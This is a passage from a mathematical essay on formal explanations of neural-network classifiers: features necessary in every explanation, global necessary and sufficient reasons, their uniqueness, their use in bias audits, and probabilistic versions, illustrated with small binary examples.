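| 100 | 0 | 0 | **1** | **1** | {2,3} |
| 101 | 1 | **0** | 1 | **0** | {1,3} |
| 110 | 1 | **0** | **0** | 1 | {1,2} |
| 111 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 | {1} |

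The lists for 101, 110 and 111 have only feature 1 in common, which confirms the earlier result for class 1.

The four inputs with $x_1=0$ have no always-present feature, because 000 has no necessary features. The other three inputs each have the list {1}, so the region's list would also be {1} without 000. Always-present features are therefore fragile, because a single unusual input among millions is enough to remove a feature from the list.

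A region's list can also stay empty after any single input is removed. Huang and colleagues use a classifier that returns 1 when at least two of three features are 1. At 111, the explanations are {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3}, so no feature is necessary. Removing 111 from class 1 leaves 110, 101 and 011, whose necessary features are {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} respectively. No feature is in all three sets, so another input would also have to be removed to get a nonempty list.

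### Why the list need not be sufficient

The features present in every explanation may not be sufficient for the decision by themselves. In class 1 of the example, feature 1 appears in every explanation, but it isn't sufficient alone for any input.

$N(x)$ is a sufficient reason exactly when $x$ has only one explanation. Every explanation of $x$ contains $N(x)$, so if $N(x)$ is sufficient, any other features could be dropped, and $N(x)$ is the only explanation. Conversely, if $x$ has only one explanation, then $N(x)$, the intersection of its explanations, is that explanation. In the example, $N(x)$ is sufficient at every input except 000 and 111, the two inputs with more than one explanation.

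If $N(R)$ is a sufficient reason for every input in $R$, then by the same argument it is the only explanation of each input. So the always-present features suffice throughout a region only when every input in the region has the same single explanation. The inputs 001, 010 and 011 form such a region.

### Always-present features and required values

In class 1 of the example, feature 1 is not only in every explanation but also has the same value, 1, at every input. These are different properties. Consider the network that predicts class 1 exactly when

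$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)>0.$$

The left side is 0 if both features are 0, 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and $2-2=0$ if both are 1. The network therefore computes parity, returning 1 when the number of ones is odd. Changing either feature changes the class at all four inputs, so every explanation of every input contains both features. But neither feature has a fixed value in either class, since class 1 contains 01 and 10 and class 0 contains 00 and 11.

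A value $a$ of feature $i$ is required for class $c$ if every input in class $c$ has $x_i=a$. If feature $i$ has a required value for class $c$ and can also take some other value $b$, then the feature is always present in the class. Changing feature $i$ from $a$ to $b$ in any input in class $c$ gives an input outside the class, because every input in the class has $x_i=a$. The prediction changes, so feature $i$ passes the test. Parity is a counterexample to the converse.

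This argument depends on the region being a whole predicted class or part of one. In the region $x_1=0$, every input has the same value of feature 1, but feature 1 is not always present in the explanations, because changing $x_1$ takes every input out of the region but not always out of its predicted class.

The converse does hold for monotonic classifiers, which are common. Huang and colleagues call a classifier monotonic if raising the value of a feature can never lower the class. Suppose the features are binary and feature $i$ is always present in class 1. If some input in class 1 had $x_i=0$, raising $x_i$ to 1 would keep the input in class 1, and feature $i$ would fail the test there. So every input in class 1 must have $x_i=1$. The same reasoning works for class 0, with the values exchanged. The example network is monotonic because none of its weights is negative, but parity isn't.

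### Global necessary reasons

A required value is the simplest kind of condition that every member of a class meets. *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro, 2025) studies such conditions in general, for classifiers with binary features and two classes. It builds on an idea from a 2019 paper by Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva.

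A condition in their language is a conjunction of literals. A literal states that two terms are equal or that they are unequal, and each term is either 0, 1 or the value $v_i$ of a feature. For example, $v_1=1\wedge v_2=v_3$ is a condition with two literals. The empty condition, with no literals, holds for every input. A condition $\varphi$ is a global necessary reason for class $c$ if

$$\forall x\in\{0,1\}^n:\quad f(x)=c\;\rightarrow\; x\models\varphi,$$

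where $x\models\varphi$ means that $x$ satisfies $\varphi$.

Calautti and colleagues give several uses for global necessary reasons. If the class is desired, such as "approve", every successful applicant must satisfy these conditions. If the class is undesired, any input that violates one of them avoids the class. The conditions can also reveal bias, as when being male is necessary for getting a loan.

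The empty condition is always a global necessary reason, but a useless one, so they look for minimal conditions. "Minimal" here refers to the set of inputs that satisfy the condition, not to its length. A minimal condition is therefore as strong as possible, and it may be long. They compare conditions in two ways:

- by cardinality, where a smaller number of inputs satisfies the better condition;
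- by inclusion, where the inputs that satisfy the better condition form a proper subset of those that satisfy the other.

Minimality by inclusion and minimality by cardinality select the same conditions. If every member of a class satisfies both $\varphi$ and $\psi$, then it also satisfies $\varphi\wedge\psi$, which is also in the language. If $\varphi$ is not minimal under one of the criteria, some condition $\psi$ is better, and at least one literal in $\psi$ must exclude an input that satisfies $\varphi$. Adding that literal to $\varphi$ gives a condition that still holds throughout the class but that fewer inputs satisfy, so it improves on $\varphi$ under both criteria.

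This argument also gives a procedure for finding a minimal condition. It starts with the empty condition and repeatedly adds a literal that every member of the class satisfies and that does not already follow from the literals in the condition, until no such literal remains. The number of literals to try grows only with the square of the number of features, but for a neural network, checking that a literal holds throughout the class requires a solver.

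The example network has four features, which give 20 literals to try, not counting trivial and equivalent ones. Only $v_1=1$ holds for every input in class 1, so it is the minimal global necessary reason. Eight of the sixteen inputs satisfy it, and six of those are in class 1. The other two have $x_1=1$ and $x_2=x_3=0$. Excluding these two inputs would require the condition "$v_2=1$ or $v_3=1$", which the language cannot express.

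Calautti and colleagues deliberately leave out disjunctions. With them, one could describe any class exactly by listing all its members, but the list could be exponentially long and unreadable. The 2019 paper allows them. It defines a counterexample to a class as a minimal set of feature values that rules the class out. In the example, the counterexamples to class 1 are $x_1=0$, and $x_2=x_3=0$. Negating them gives $x_1=1$, and "$x_2=1$ or $x_3=1$", which together describe the class exactly.

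Equalities between features are a limited substitute for disjunction. The condition $v_1\neq v_2$ covers two cases, 01 and 10, and for the parity network it describes class 1 exactly. No condition on the value of a single feature gives any information about that class.

Calautti and colleagues stress that their notion differs fundamentally from the global necessity of Bassan and colleagues, which requires a feature to be necessary at every input in the whole space, regardless of class. They are right about the whole space, but when the region is a predicted class, the two notions are connected in one direction. Suppose every member of the class satisfies a literal that relates $v_i$ to 0, to 1 or to another feature. Changing feature $i$ alone makes the literal false, so the changed input is no longer in the class. Feature $i$ is therefore present in every explanation of every input in the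 class.

The reverse does not hold, and parity with three features is a counterexample. Class 1 contains the inputs 100, 010, 001 and 111. Changing any feature changes the class, so every explanation of every input includes all three features. But no feature has a fixed value in class 1, and no two features are always equal or always unequal. The table compares the three notions for class 1 of several classifiers.

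| Classifier | Required values | Minimal global necessary reason | Always-present features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example network | $x_1=1$ | $v_1=1$ | 1 |
| Parity of two features | none | $v_1\neq v_2$ | 1, 2 |
| Parity of three features | none | the empty condition | 1, 2, 3 |
| At least two of three features are 1 | none | the empty condition | none |

An applicant learns more from a global necessary reason than from a list of features present in every explanation. "You must have passed the exam" tells the applicant which result is needed, which they could not learn from "the exam result is in every explanation." However, a class can depend on a feature at every one of its inputs even when there is no simple condition to report.

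### Features with more than two values

If feature $i$ can take any value in a set $V_i$, such as an interval, then it is always present in $R$ if

$$\forall x\in R\;\;\exists v\in V_i:\quad f(x_{i\to v})\neq f(x).$$

The changed value $v$ may be different for every input. Capdevielle and Cifuentes illustrate the test at a single input with a decision tree that recommends films. For a film from 2005 that lasts 90 minutes, has a rating of 0.85 and isn't historical, the explanations are {duration, rating} and {duration, year}. Duration is in both, so it is necessary, and the tree would classify the film differently at some other duration. We can't tell from this which duration that is, or whether it is realistic for a film.

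The extra quantifier also means that a single value that changes the prediction is enough to prove the feature necessary at that input. Finding a hundred values that leave the prediction unchanged doesn't prove the feature unnecessary, because another value might still change it.

Some models require testing only a few values of a feature. A decision tree compares a feature with a finite number of thresholds, so, as Capdevielle and Cifuentes point out, one value from each interval between them is enough. For a monotonic classifier, the feature's lowest and highest values are enough, because if both give the same class, so does every value in between. A ReLU network has no such shortcut in general, because its output can rise and fall many times as one feature varies.

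To refute the claim that feature $i$ is in every explanation of every input in a region, one has to find an input in the region at which no value of the feature changes the class. This requires searching for an input and checking all values of the feature there, whereas most verifiers are built to search for a single counterexample.

Whether a feature is always present can depend heavily on the range of values. If the features of the example network are real numbers between 0 and 1, class 1 means $2x_1+x_2+x_3>2$. At 000, raising $x_1$ to 1 brings the sum only to 2, which isn't enough to change the class, so feature 1 is not always present in the whole space. But suppose $x_1$ can go up to 1.1. With $x_1=1.1$, the sum is at least 2.2, so the class is 1 whatever the other features are. With $x_1=0$, the sum is at most 2, so the class is 0. Changing $x_1$ alone can therefore change the class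 of any input, which makes feature 1 always present in the whole space.

If the features of a linear classifier have no limits, every feature with a nonzero weight appears in every explanation, because a large enough change in any one of them outweighs the rest. The list of these features then shows only which weights are nonzero. Each feature needs realistic limits for the list to be informative.

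Allowing more values can also shorten the list, since it adds inputs to the region as well as ways to change them. When the parity network's two features are binary, both appear in every explanation. If they can take any value from 0 to 1, the same formula gives class 1 for every input except 00 and 11. At the input (0.5, 0.5), changing one feature cannot bring the sum to 0 or 2, so neither feature is necessary there, and the list for the whole space is empty.

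### Is the list usually empty?

A skeptic could say that all of this is of little use because the list will nearly always be empty. Capdevielle and Cifuentes themselves note that necessity is a strong condition, and over the whole input space with binary features it is extremely strong. Feature $i$ is always present there only if changing it always changes the class, which means that the classifier has the form

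$$f(x)=x_i\oplus g(\text{the other features}),$$

where $\oplus$ is parity and $g$ can be any function. With four features, one in 256 of all possible classifiers has this form for a given $i$. With ten features, the share is one in $2^{512}$.

Trained networks are not random functions, so these numbers alone are weak evidence about them. But sensible behavior such as monotonicity makes the condition even more restrictive. Suppose a classifier with binary features is monotonic and feature $i$ is always present in the whole space. Then for any two inputs that differ only in feature $i$, the classifier must return 1 for the input with $x_i=1$ and 0 for the other. So it returns 1 exactly when $x_i=1$ and ignores every other feature.

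An input has a necessary feature only if changing a single feature can change the prediction. If a region contains even one input where no single-feature change can do this, the region has no always-present features. For an image classifier with thousands of pixels, I expect most ordinary photographs to be such inputs, since one pixel rarely determines what a picture shows.

 

Constraints between features can also leave the list empty. Cooper and Amgoud point out that the standard definitions suit independent features. Suppose three binary features record whether a car is red, blue or green, and exactly one of them is 1. Changing only one of them always produces an impossible car. If the perturbation domain contains only possible cars, none of the three features is ever necessary, even if the classifier depends only on color.

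A feature that is not in every explanation across the whole input space may still be in every explanation within a smaller region. A question about declined applicants, for example, concerns only the explanations for those applicants. In Darwiche and Hirth's admissions classifier, no applicant is admitted without passing the entrance exam, so the exam is in every explanation for the class "admit", though not in every explanation across the whole space.

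With real-valued features, a small enough ball around an input $x$ has exactly the same always-present features, $N(x)$, as $x$ itself. Suppose changing feature $i$ to $v$ changes the prediction at $x$, and neither $x$ nor the changed input lies exactly on the boundary between classes. The output of a ReLU network varies continuously, so the same change also changes the prediction at every input close enough to $x$. No ball around $x$ can have always-present features outside $N(x)$, so if $N(x)$ is empty, shrinking the ball doesn't add any.

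The reply is weaker when someone chooses the region after seeing the results. The largest region in which feature 1 is always present is the set of inputs at which feature 1 is necessary, so finding that feature 1 is necessary throughout that region is uninformative. Dropping 000 from the region $x_1=0$ is reasonable if no real applicant could have those values. If it is dropped only because keeping it would shorten the list, the result means much less, and an honest report would mention the exclusion.

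Counting inputs avoids this problem because it doesn't require choosing a region to fit the answer. Capdevielle and Cifuentes call a feature useful if changing it alone changes the prediction for at least one input, and propose scoring each feature by the number of such inputs. In the example, feature 1 scores 6 out of 8, and features 2 and 3 score 2 each. A feature present in every explanation across the whole space would score 8. They computed these scores for three datasets and found that the rankings were consistent with those of other scoring methods.

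The score also helps prevent a mistake in audits for bias, which is to assume that a region has no biased decisions because a protected feature is missing from its list. Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as gender, can change it. For a single protected feature, this means that the feature is necessary at that input. Every decision in a region is therefore biased if the feature is always present there, but its absence from the list shows only that at least one decision is free of this bias. If feature 1 in the example were protected, it would be missing from the list for the whole space, yet six of the eight decisions would be biased.

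When the list of always-present features is empty, one can also look for a group of features instead of a single one. Bassan and colleagues call a set of features a global contrastive reason if, at every input, changing only features in that set can change the prediction. They prove that such a set shares at least one feature with every sufficient reason of every input. A global contrastive reason with one feature is therefore an always-present feature of the whole space. The example has no such feature, but {1,2} and {1,3} are both global contrastive reasons. Because {1,2} is one, every explanation of every input contains feature 1 or feature 2.

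## One set of features sufficient for every input in a region

A lender that drops questions from its application form has to feed the network made-up values in place of the missing answers, and these values must never change a decision. The remaining features must therefore be a common sufficient set, meaning that they are a sufficient reason for every applicant. The lender can't rely on the always-present features alone, because they may not suffice for even one applicant.

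When the region is the whole input space, Bassan and colleagues call such a set $S$ a global sufficient reason. The condition is

$$\forall x,z\in\mathbb{F}:\quad f(x_S;z_{\bar S})=f(x).$$

In other words, any two inputs that agree on $S$ are in the same class. In the example network, {1,2,3} is a global sufficient reason. The set {1,2} is not, because the inputs 1000 and 1010 agree on features 1 and 2 but are in different classes.

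Bassan and colleagues point out that some of the literature uses "global abductive explanation" for a different concept, a feature assignment that guarantees one particular class.

### Why the whole space has only one minimal set

The whole input space has exactly one minimal global sufficient reason, although a single input can have exponentially many explanations. It is unique because the features shared by any two global sufficient reasons also form a global sufficient reason. Bassan and colleagues prove this by contradiction, but there is also a short direct proof.

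Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be global sufficient reasons, and let $x$ and $y$ be any two inputs that agree on $S_1\cap S_2$. We have to show that $f(x)=f(y)$.

1. Build a third input $w$ that takes its values from $x$ on $S_1$ and from $y$ everywhere else.
2. Since $w$ agrees with $x$ on $S_1$, and $S_1$ is a global sufficient reason, $f(w)=f(x)$.
3. The input $w$ also agrees with $y$ on $S_2$. On the features of $S_2$ outside $S_1$, it has the values of $y$ by construction. On the features in both sets it has the values of $x$, but $x$ and $y$ agree there.
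4. Since $S_2$ is a global sufficient reason, $f(w)=f(y)$, and so $f(x)=f(y)$.

If the network had two different minimal global sufficient reasons, their intersection would be a smaller global sufficient reason, which contradicts their minimality. So there is only one minimal global sufficient reason, and it is also the smallest because every other global sufficient reason contains it.

The intersection can be empty only if the network is constant. All inputs agree on the empty set, so if the empty set is a global sufficient reason, the network puts every input in the same class.

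The proof works for any number of values per feature and any number of classes. However, it requires $w$ to be a legitimate input, so the network must accept every combination of feature values.

The deletion method works here too. At each step, it now checks for two inputs that agree on the remaining features but differ in class. There is only one minimal set, so the order in which the method tries the features no longer affects the result. Here are two runs on the example network.

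| Check | Order 1, 2, 3, 4 | Order 4, 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {2,3,4} fails at 0110 and 1110: keep 1 | {1,2,3} suffices: drop 4 |
| 2 | {1,3,4} fails at 1000 and 1100: keep 2 | {1,2} fails at 1000 and 1010: keep 3 |
| 3 | {1,2,4} fails at 1000 and 1010: keep 3 | {1,3} fails at 1000 and 1100: keep 2 |
| 4 | {1,2,3} suffices: drop 4 | {2,3} fails at 0110 and 1110: keep 1 |
| Result | {1,2,3} | {1,2,3} |

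For the single input 0000, the same two orders gave {2,3} and {1}.

### Which features the minimal set contains

Write $S^*$ for the minimal global sufficient reason. Bassan and colleagues show that it consists of the features that are necessary at some input:

$$S^*=\bigcup_{x\in\mathbb{F}}N(x).$$

The always-present features are the intersection of the same sets $N(x)$. In the example, the intersection over the whole space is empty and the union is {1,2,3}.

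Suppose first that feature $i$ is necessary at some input $x$. Then, as shown earlier, the set of all other features is not sufficient at $x$. Every global sufficient reason must therefore contain $i$, and so must $S^*$.

Now suppose that $i$ belongs to $S^*$. Every global sufficient reason contains $S^*$, so the set of all features except $i$ can't be one. So there are two inputs that differ only in feature $i$ and have different classes, which makes $i$ necessary at both.

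The features outside $S^*$ are redundant at every input. Let $i$ be such a feature, let $S$ be a sufficient reason for $x$, and let $z$ be any input that agrees with $x$ on $S\setminus\{i\}$. Replacing $z_i$ with $x_i$ gives an input that agrees with $x$ on all of $S$, so it has the same class as $x$. Changing feature $i$ alone never changes the class, so $z$ also has the same class as $x$. Therefore $S\setminus\{i\}$ is also a sufficient reason for $x$.

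The paper's result is correct, but its proof skips a step by going directly from "not necessary at any input" to "redundant at every input". The corresponding step for a single input is wrong, because feature 1 is neither necessary nor redundant at 0000. The step in the proof is valid only because feature $i$ is unnecessary at every input, including those that the argument reaches by changing other features.

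Every feature is therefore either necessary for some input in the region or redundant for all of them, and every explanation of every input lies inside $S^*$. To find $S^*$, one can test each feature separately, rather than deleting features in sequence, by searching for two inputs that differ only in that feature and have different classes. These searches can run in parallel.

### Regions with several minimal sets

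Smaller regions can have more than one minimal common sufficient set. If the region is the single input 1110, its common sufficient sets are its sufficient reasons, and the minimal ones are {1,2} and {1,3}. Their intersection, {1}, is not sufficient.

The proof fails at its last step. Let $x=1110$ and $y=1000$, which agree on feature 1. With $S_1=\{1,2\}$ and $S_2=\{1,3\}$, the mixed input is $w=1100$, which is in class 1, as the proof requires. The last step requires $\{1,3\}$ to be sufficient at $w$ or $y$, but neither input is in the region, and $\{1,3\}$ is not sufficient at either.

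The proof does work for a predicted class, because changing the free features never takes an input out of its class. Bassan and colleagues state uniqueness for the whole space, so the version here is derived from the definitions and is not their theorem. Let $R$ be all the inputs in one class, and let the free features take any values. Suppose $S_1$ and $S_2$ are common sufficient sets for $R$, $x$ is in $R$, and $y$ is any input that agrees with $x$ on $S_1\cap S_2$. Build $w$ as before, so that it agrees with $x$ on $S_1$ and with $y$ on $S_2$. Because $S_1$ is sufficient at $x$, $w$ has the same class as $x$ and is therefore in $R$. $S_2$ is then sufficient at $w$, so $f(y)=f(w)=f(x)$, and $S_1\cap S_2$ is also a common sufficient set for $R$.

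A test for other regions can also be derived. Let $U(R)$ be the set of features that are necessary at some input of $R$. Every common sufficient set for $R$ contains $U(R)$. If the free features can take any values, the region has exactly one minimal common sufficient set precisely when $U(R)$ is itself a common sufficient set. If $U(R)$ is a common sufficient set, it lies inside all the others, so it is the only minimal one. Conversely, suppose there is only one minimal set, and let $i$ be a feature in it. The set of all features except $i$ can't be a common sufficient set, because it would contain a minimal one without $i$. So changing $i$ alone changes the class of some input in $R$, and $i$ belongs to $U(R)$. For the single input 1110, $U(R)$ is {1}, which isn't sufficient.

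The perturbation domain matters as much as the region. Suppose a form contains both an applicant's age and year of birth, and the perturbation domain includes only records in which the two match. Either feature determines the other, so if the network's decision depends only on age, each feature alone is a common sufficient set. Their intersection is empty, and the empty set is not sufficient. The mixed input $w$ would combine one applicant's age with another's year of birth, which the domain excludes. Neither feature can change alone, so neither is necessary at any input, but neither is redundant.

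| Region | Perturbation domain | Minimal common sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|
| Whole space | All inputs | {1,2,3} |
| Class 1 | All inputs | {1,2,3} |
| Box $x_1=0$ | All inputs | {1} |
| Box $x_1=0$ | The same box | the empty set |
| Box $x_1=x_2=x_3=0$ | All inputs | {1} and {2,3} |
| The input 1110 | All inputs | {1,2} and {1,3} |

Uniqueness holds whenever the region and the perturbation domain are the same box, as in the fourth row, because the box is then a complete input space and the original proof applies to it. Uniqueness for the whole space also holds if each input's free features may move only a limited distance from that input. The mixed input $w$ is no farther from $x$ or $y$ than they are from each other, so no change in the proof exceeds the limit.

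When a region has several minimal sets, the order in which the deletion method tries the features again decides which one it finds.

### The two classes have the same set

In the table, class 1 and the whole space have the same minimal set. This is true of every network with two classes if the free features can take any values. Suppose $S$ is sufficient at every input in class 1, and let $y$ be an input in class 0. No input in class 1 agrees with $y$ on $S$, because $y$ would then have to be in class 1 too. So every input that agrees with $y$ on $S$ is in class 0, and $S$ is sufficient at $y$. A common sufficient set for one class is therefore a global sufficient reason.

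A set of features that explains all declined applications thus also explains all approved ones. It shows which features matter to the boundary between the two classes, but not what is specific to either class. The always-present features can differ between the classes. In the example, they are {1} for class 1, while class 0 has none.

With three classes, the sets can differ between classes. Suppose a lender declines every applicant without an income, offers a large loan to the remaining homeowners, and offers everyone else a small one. Income alone is a common sufficient set for the declined applicants, because owning a home would not change the decision. For each of the other two classes, the minimal set contains both income and home ownership.

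### Hitting sets across many inputs

Bassan and colleagues prove that every global sufficient reason shares a feature with every contrastive reason of every input. This follows from the duality between sufficient and contrastive reasons at a single input $x$, where a set of features is sufficient exactly when it shares a feature with every contrastive reason of $x$. By the same duality, any set that shares a feature with every contrastive reason of every input is a global sufficient reason. Both results also hold for any region, using only the contrastive reasons of the inputs in that region.

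The smallest global sufficient reason is therefore the smallest set that shares at least one feature with each of these contrastive reasons. In the example, the minimal contrastive reasons across all sixteen inputs are {1}, {2}, {3}, {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3}. The set must contain features 1, 2 and 3 because each is a contrastive reason by itself, and {1,2,3} also shares a feature with each of the other three sets, so it is the answer.

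When the region is the whole input space, only single-feature contrastive reasons need to be checked. Suppose changing the features in a set $C$ can change the class of $x$. If those changes are made one at a time, the class must change at some step, and that step alters only one feature. At 0000, for instance, {1,2} is a contrastive reason. Changing feature 1 gives 1000, still in class 0, and changing feature 2 then gives 1100, in class 1, so {2} is a contrastive reason at 1000. Any set that meets all the single-feature contrastive reasons therefore meets the larger ones as well. In a smaller region, the larger ones can matter because the intermediate input may lie outside the region. If the region is 0000 alone, the set only has to meet {1,2} and {1,3}, so either {1} or {2,3} is enough.

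Bassan and colleagues illustrate the duality with an example that no network on the full input space can produce. They suppose that the contrastive reasons across all inputs are {1,2}, {2,3,4} and {4,5,6}, and give {2,4} as the smallest set that intersects all three. But {1,4}, {2,5} and {2,6} are the same size and also intersect all three, so there would be four smallest global sufficient reasons, whereas their own theorem allows only one. The example also lacks a single-feature contrastive reason, although {1,2} can be a contrastive reason for one input only if {1} or {2} is a contrastive reason for the same or another input.

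The family is possible for a single input. Consider the classifier

$$f=(x_1\vee x_2)\wedge(x_2\vee x_3\vee x_4)\wedge(x_4\vee x_5\vee x_6).$$

At the input 111111, the class changes exactly when all the features in one of the three brackets turn to 0, so these brackets are the minimal contrastive reasons. The four two-feature sets are the smallest explanations of that input. Across the whole space, each of the six features can change the class somewhere, so the global sufficient reason is {1,2,3,4,5,6}. The slip affects the illustration but not the theorems. A lemma in the paper's appendix also swaps the sufficient and contrastive reasons, though the theorem it comes from is correct.

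The duality also holds in the other direction, from global contrastive reasons to the sufficient reasons of every input, but the smallest global contrastive reason need not be unique. The example network has two, {1,2} and {1,3}.

### Why the set is often large

*Unifying Formal Explanations* argues that global sufficient reasons are too strict to be informative. A global sufficient reason can omit a feature only if that feature is redundant at every input, so in practice it often contains nearly all the features.

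A feature with very little influence can cause this. Suppose training had given feature 4 of the example network a weight of 0.01 instead of zero. At 1000 and 0110, the weighted sum $2x_1+x_2+x_3$ exactly equals the threshold of 2, so setting $x_4$ to 1 would move both inputs into class 1, and feature 4 would join the set. Raising the threshold to 2.5 would not change the original network's predictions on binary inputs, and the weight of 0.01 would then have no effect on them. If the features could take any value from 0 to 1, however, some inputs would have sums just below 2.5, and feature 4 would be in the set again. Training seldom makes a weight exactly zero unless something in the method drives it to zero.

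A global sufficient reason can also be large even when every input has a small sufficient reason, so its size is a poor guide to how complicated the individual decisions are. For example, a classifier might have ten selector features and 1,024 data features. The selectors, read as a binary number, pick out the data feature whose value is the class. For any input, the ten selectors and the selected data feature are a sufficient reason with only eleven features. But each data feature decides the class for some setting of the selectors, so the global sufficient reason contains all 1,034 features.

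The objection is convincing if the explanation is meant to give a person a short summary of how a network works. One response is to choose a smaller region, though a region chosen only because its set of sufficient features is small deserves the same suspicion as before. Another is to let the explanation fail on some inputs, but *Unifying Formal Explanations* proves that the explanation is then no longer unique.

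A third way is to report several sets and how many inputs each one explains. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) does this for collections of images that a network treats alike, such as all the ships it classifies correctly. Its features are concepts such as "harbour" or "forest", rather than pixels, and a procedure can erase these concepts from the network's internal representation of an image. An explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction no matter which other concepts are erased. Because one image can have thousands of explanations, the method first finds some for each image, then pools them and tests each one on all the other images. The result is a histogram of how many images each set explains.

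For class 1 of the example network, such a histogram would have two entries, {1,2} and {1,3}. Each explains four of the six inputs, and together they explain all six. The histogram is more informative than the single set {1,2,3} because it shows that no input needs all three features. Canizales and colleagues likewise report that a few short explanations cover a large majority of the images they examined.

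But their guarantee is weaker. To avoid testing every combination of concepts, they assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the network away from its original prediction. They support this assumption with experiments but don't prove it for the networks they study. The counts also apply only to the images in the collection, whereas a global sufficient reason holds for every possible input.

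### What the omitted features prove

Even when $S^*$ is large, changing any or all of the features outside it, to any values, never changes the class of any input. The lender in the opening example could therefore remove those questions from its form without changing any decision. A common sufficient set for a smaller region gives the same guarantee for the applicants in that region. If the region has several minimal sets, the lender could choose the one whose answers are cheapest to collect.

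The guarantee is most useful for protected features such as gender. Darwiche and Hirth call a classifier biased if changing only protected features can alter at least one of its decisions. Bassan and colleagues note that a classifier is unbiased exactly when all its protected features are redundant everywhere, so an auditor only has to check whether $S^*$ contains a protected feature. If changing several protected features together alters the class, then changing them one at a time must alter it at some step, so checking each feature separately is enough.

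A biased classifier can still make unbiased decisions, and the explanations of those decisions may show that the classifier is biased. Darwiche and Hirth describe an admissions rule that accepts applicants who have good grades and either passed the exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Gender and hometown are protected features. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. Her grades and exam result are one explanation of her admission, and because they guarantee it whatever her gender and hometown, the decision is unbiased. Her grades and hometown are another explanation, and Darwiche and Hirth prove that a classifier is biased if any explanation of its decisions contains a protected feature. For example, Nancy and Heather are both women with good grades who failed the exam, but the rule admits only Heather, because she comes from a rich hometown.

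For this rule, $S^*$ contains all four features, which is enough to establish bias but doesn't identify the applicants affected. *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI* (2021) describes a way to characterize all of a classifier's biased decisions instead of testing decisions one at a time. In this example, the biased decisions are those about applicants with good grades who failed the exam. Protected features make no difference to anyone else, because applicants with good grades who passed the exam are always admitted and applicants with poor grades are always rejected.

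The test can also be too strict, because one pair of inputs is enough to put gender in $S^*$ even if no real applicant resembles either input. An auditor who finds a protected feature in $S^*$ should therefore look at the pair of inputs that put it there.

The absence of gender from $S^*$ proves only that the gender field does not affect the network's output. If another feature, such as occupation, is closely related to gender among real applicants, the network can still treat men and women differently on average. Bassan and colleagues connect the requirement that protected features be redundant to a criterion called "fairness through unawareness", which guarantees only that the network does not use those features directly.

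## Explanations that may fail on some inputs

If the minimal global sufficient reason is too large, a user can accept an explanation that holds for most inputs instead of all. Bassan, Huang and Katz study this option in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, replacing the guarantee with a probability.

### An averaged guarantee

Let $\mathcal{D}$ be a probability distribution over inputs. Draw an input $x$ from it, keep the values of the features in $S$, and redraw the others from the inputs that share those values. The value of $S$ is the probability that the class stays the same:

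$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D}\Bigl[\Pr_{z\sim\mathcal D}\bigl(f(z)=f(x)\mid z_S=x_S\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The set $S$ is a global $\delta$-sufficient reason if $v(S)\ge\delta$. If $\delta=1$ and every input has positive probability, this is equivalent to the exact definition.

To compute $v(S)$ by hand, one can sort the inputs into groups whose members agree on $S$. If a share $p$ of a group is in class 1, two inputs drawn independently from the group have the same class with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. Then $v(S)$ is the average of this probability over the groups, weighted by each group's probability.

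The example network predicts class 1 when $x_1=1$ and at least one of $x_2$ and $x_3$ is 1. If all inputs are equally likely, the value for $S=\{1\}$ is the average of the contributions from two groups. The group with $x_1=0$ is entirely in class 0 and contributes 1. In the group with $x_1=1$, three quarters of the inputs are in class 1, so it contributes $(3/4)^2+(1/4)^2=0.625$. The average is 0.8125. The other values follow in the same way, and adding feature 4 changes none of them.

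| Set | Value |
|---|---|
| the empty set | 0.531 |
| {2} or {3} | 0.5625 |
| {2,3} | 0.625 |
| {1} | 0.8125 |
| {1,2} or {1,3} | 0.875 |
| {1,2,3} | 1 |

At $\delta=0.8$, the only minimal set is {1}, so one feature replaces the three in the exact answer. At $\delta=0.85$, both {1,2} and {1,3} are minimal, so the minimal set is no longer unique, as it was in the exact case. Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that the number of minimal sets can be exponential. Their example is a classifier that returns the majority value of an odd number of features. With 21 features and a suitable threshold, every set of 11 features is minimal, so there are 352,716 minimal sets.

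A contrastive version measures how often the class changes when the features in $S$ are redrawn and the others keep their values. This frequency is $v_{\mathrm{con}}(S)=1-v(\bar S)$, and $S$ is a global $\delta$-contrastive reason if it is at least $\delta$. In the example, $v_{\mathrm{con}}$ is 0.375 for feature 1 and 0.125 for feature 2.

Setting $\delta=1$ does not recover the exact definition of a contrastive reason, although the paper says it does so for both kinds of reason. The exact definition requires only that some change alters the prediction, while $\delta=1$ requires that a random change always does. With two classes, $p^2+(1-p)^2$ is never below 1/2, so $v_{\mathrm{con}}$ never exceeds 1/2 and no set reaches a higher threshold. In the example, {1,2} is an exact global contrastive reason, but its value is 0.4375.

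### What the average hides

The value 0.8125 for {1} averages very different cases. Holding feature 1 fixed always preserves the class at inputs with $x_1=0$, and preserves it with probability 0.75 at every input in class 1. At 1000 and 1001 the probability is only 0.25, so the supposed explanation leads to the wrong class more often than the right one.

This problem is worse when one class is rare. Suppose a network flags a payment only when all ten of its binary features equal 1, and all inputs are equally likely. The network then flags one input in 1,024, and the empty set has a value of 0.998. At $\delta=0.99$, the minimal explanation of the network therefore contains no features. This explanation fails at the flagged input, where redrawing all the features preserves the class with probability 1/1,024.

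The threshold $\delta$ limits how common such failures are. If $v(S)\ge\delta$, then the inputs at which the class stays the same with probability 1/2 or less have a total probability of at most $2(1-\delta)$, which is 2% for $\delta=0.99$. An auditor would still have to find out which inputs these are, since they could all be applicants from one small group.

The definition also uses the same distribution for the region and the perturbation domain. When the region is a predicted class, this makes the empty set sufficient, as in the exact case. To avoid this, one has to draw $x$ from the class and $z$ from the whole space. For class 1 of the example, {1} then has the value 0.75 and {1,2} has the value 5/6.

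### Why more features help on average

Adding a feature to $S$ never lowers $v(S)$, a property called monotonicity. The new feature splits each group in two, and the classes are at least as well separated in the halves as in the whole. For binary features and two classes, adding feature $t$ raises the value by

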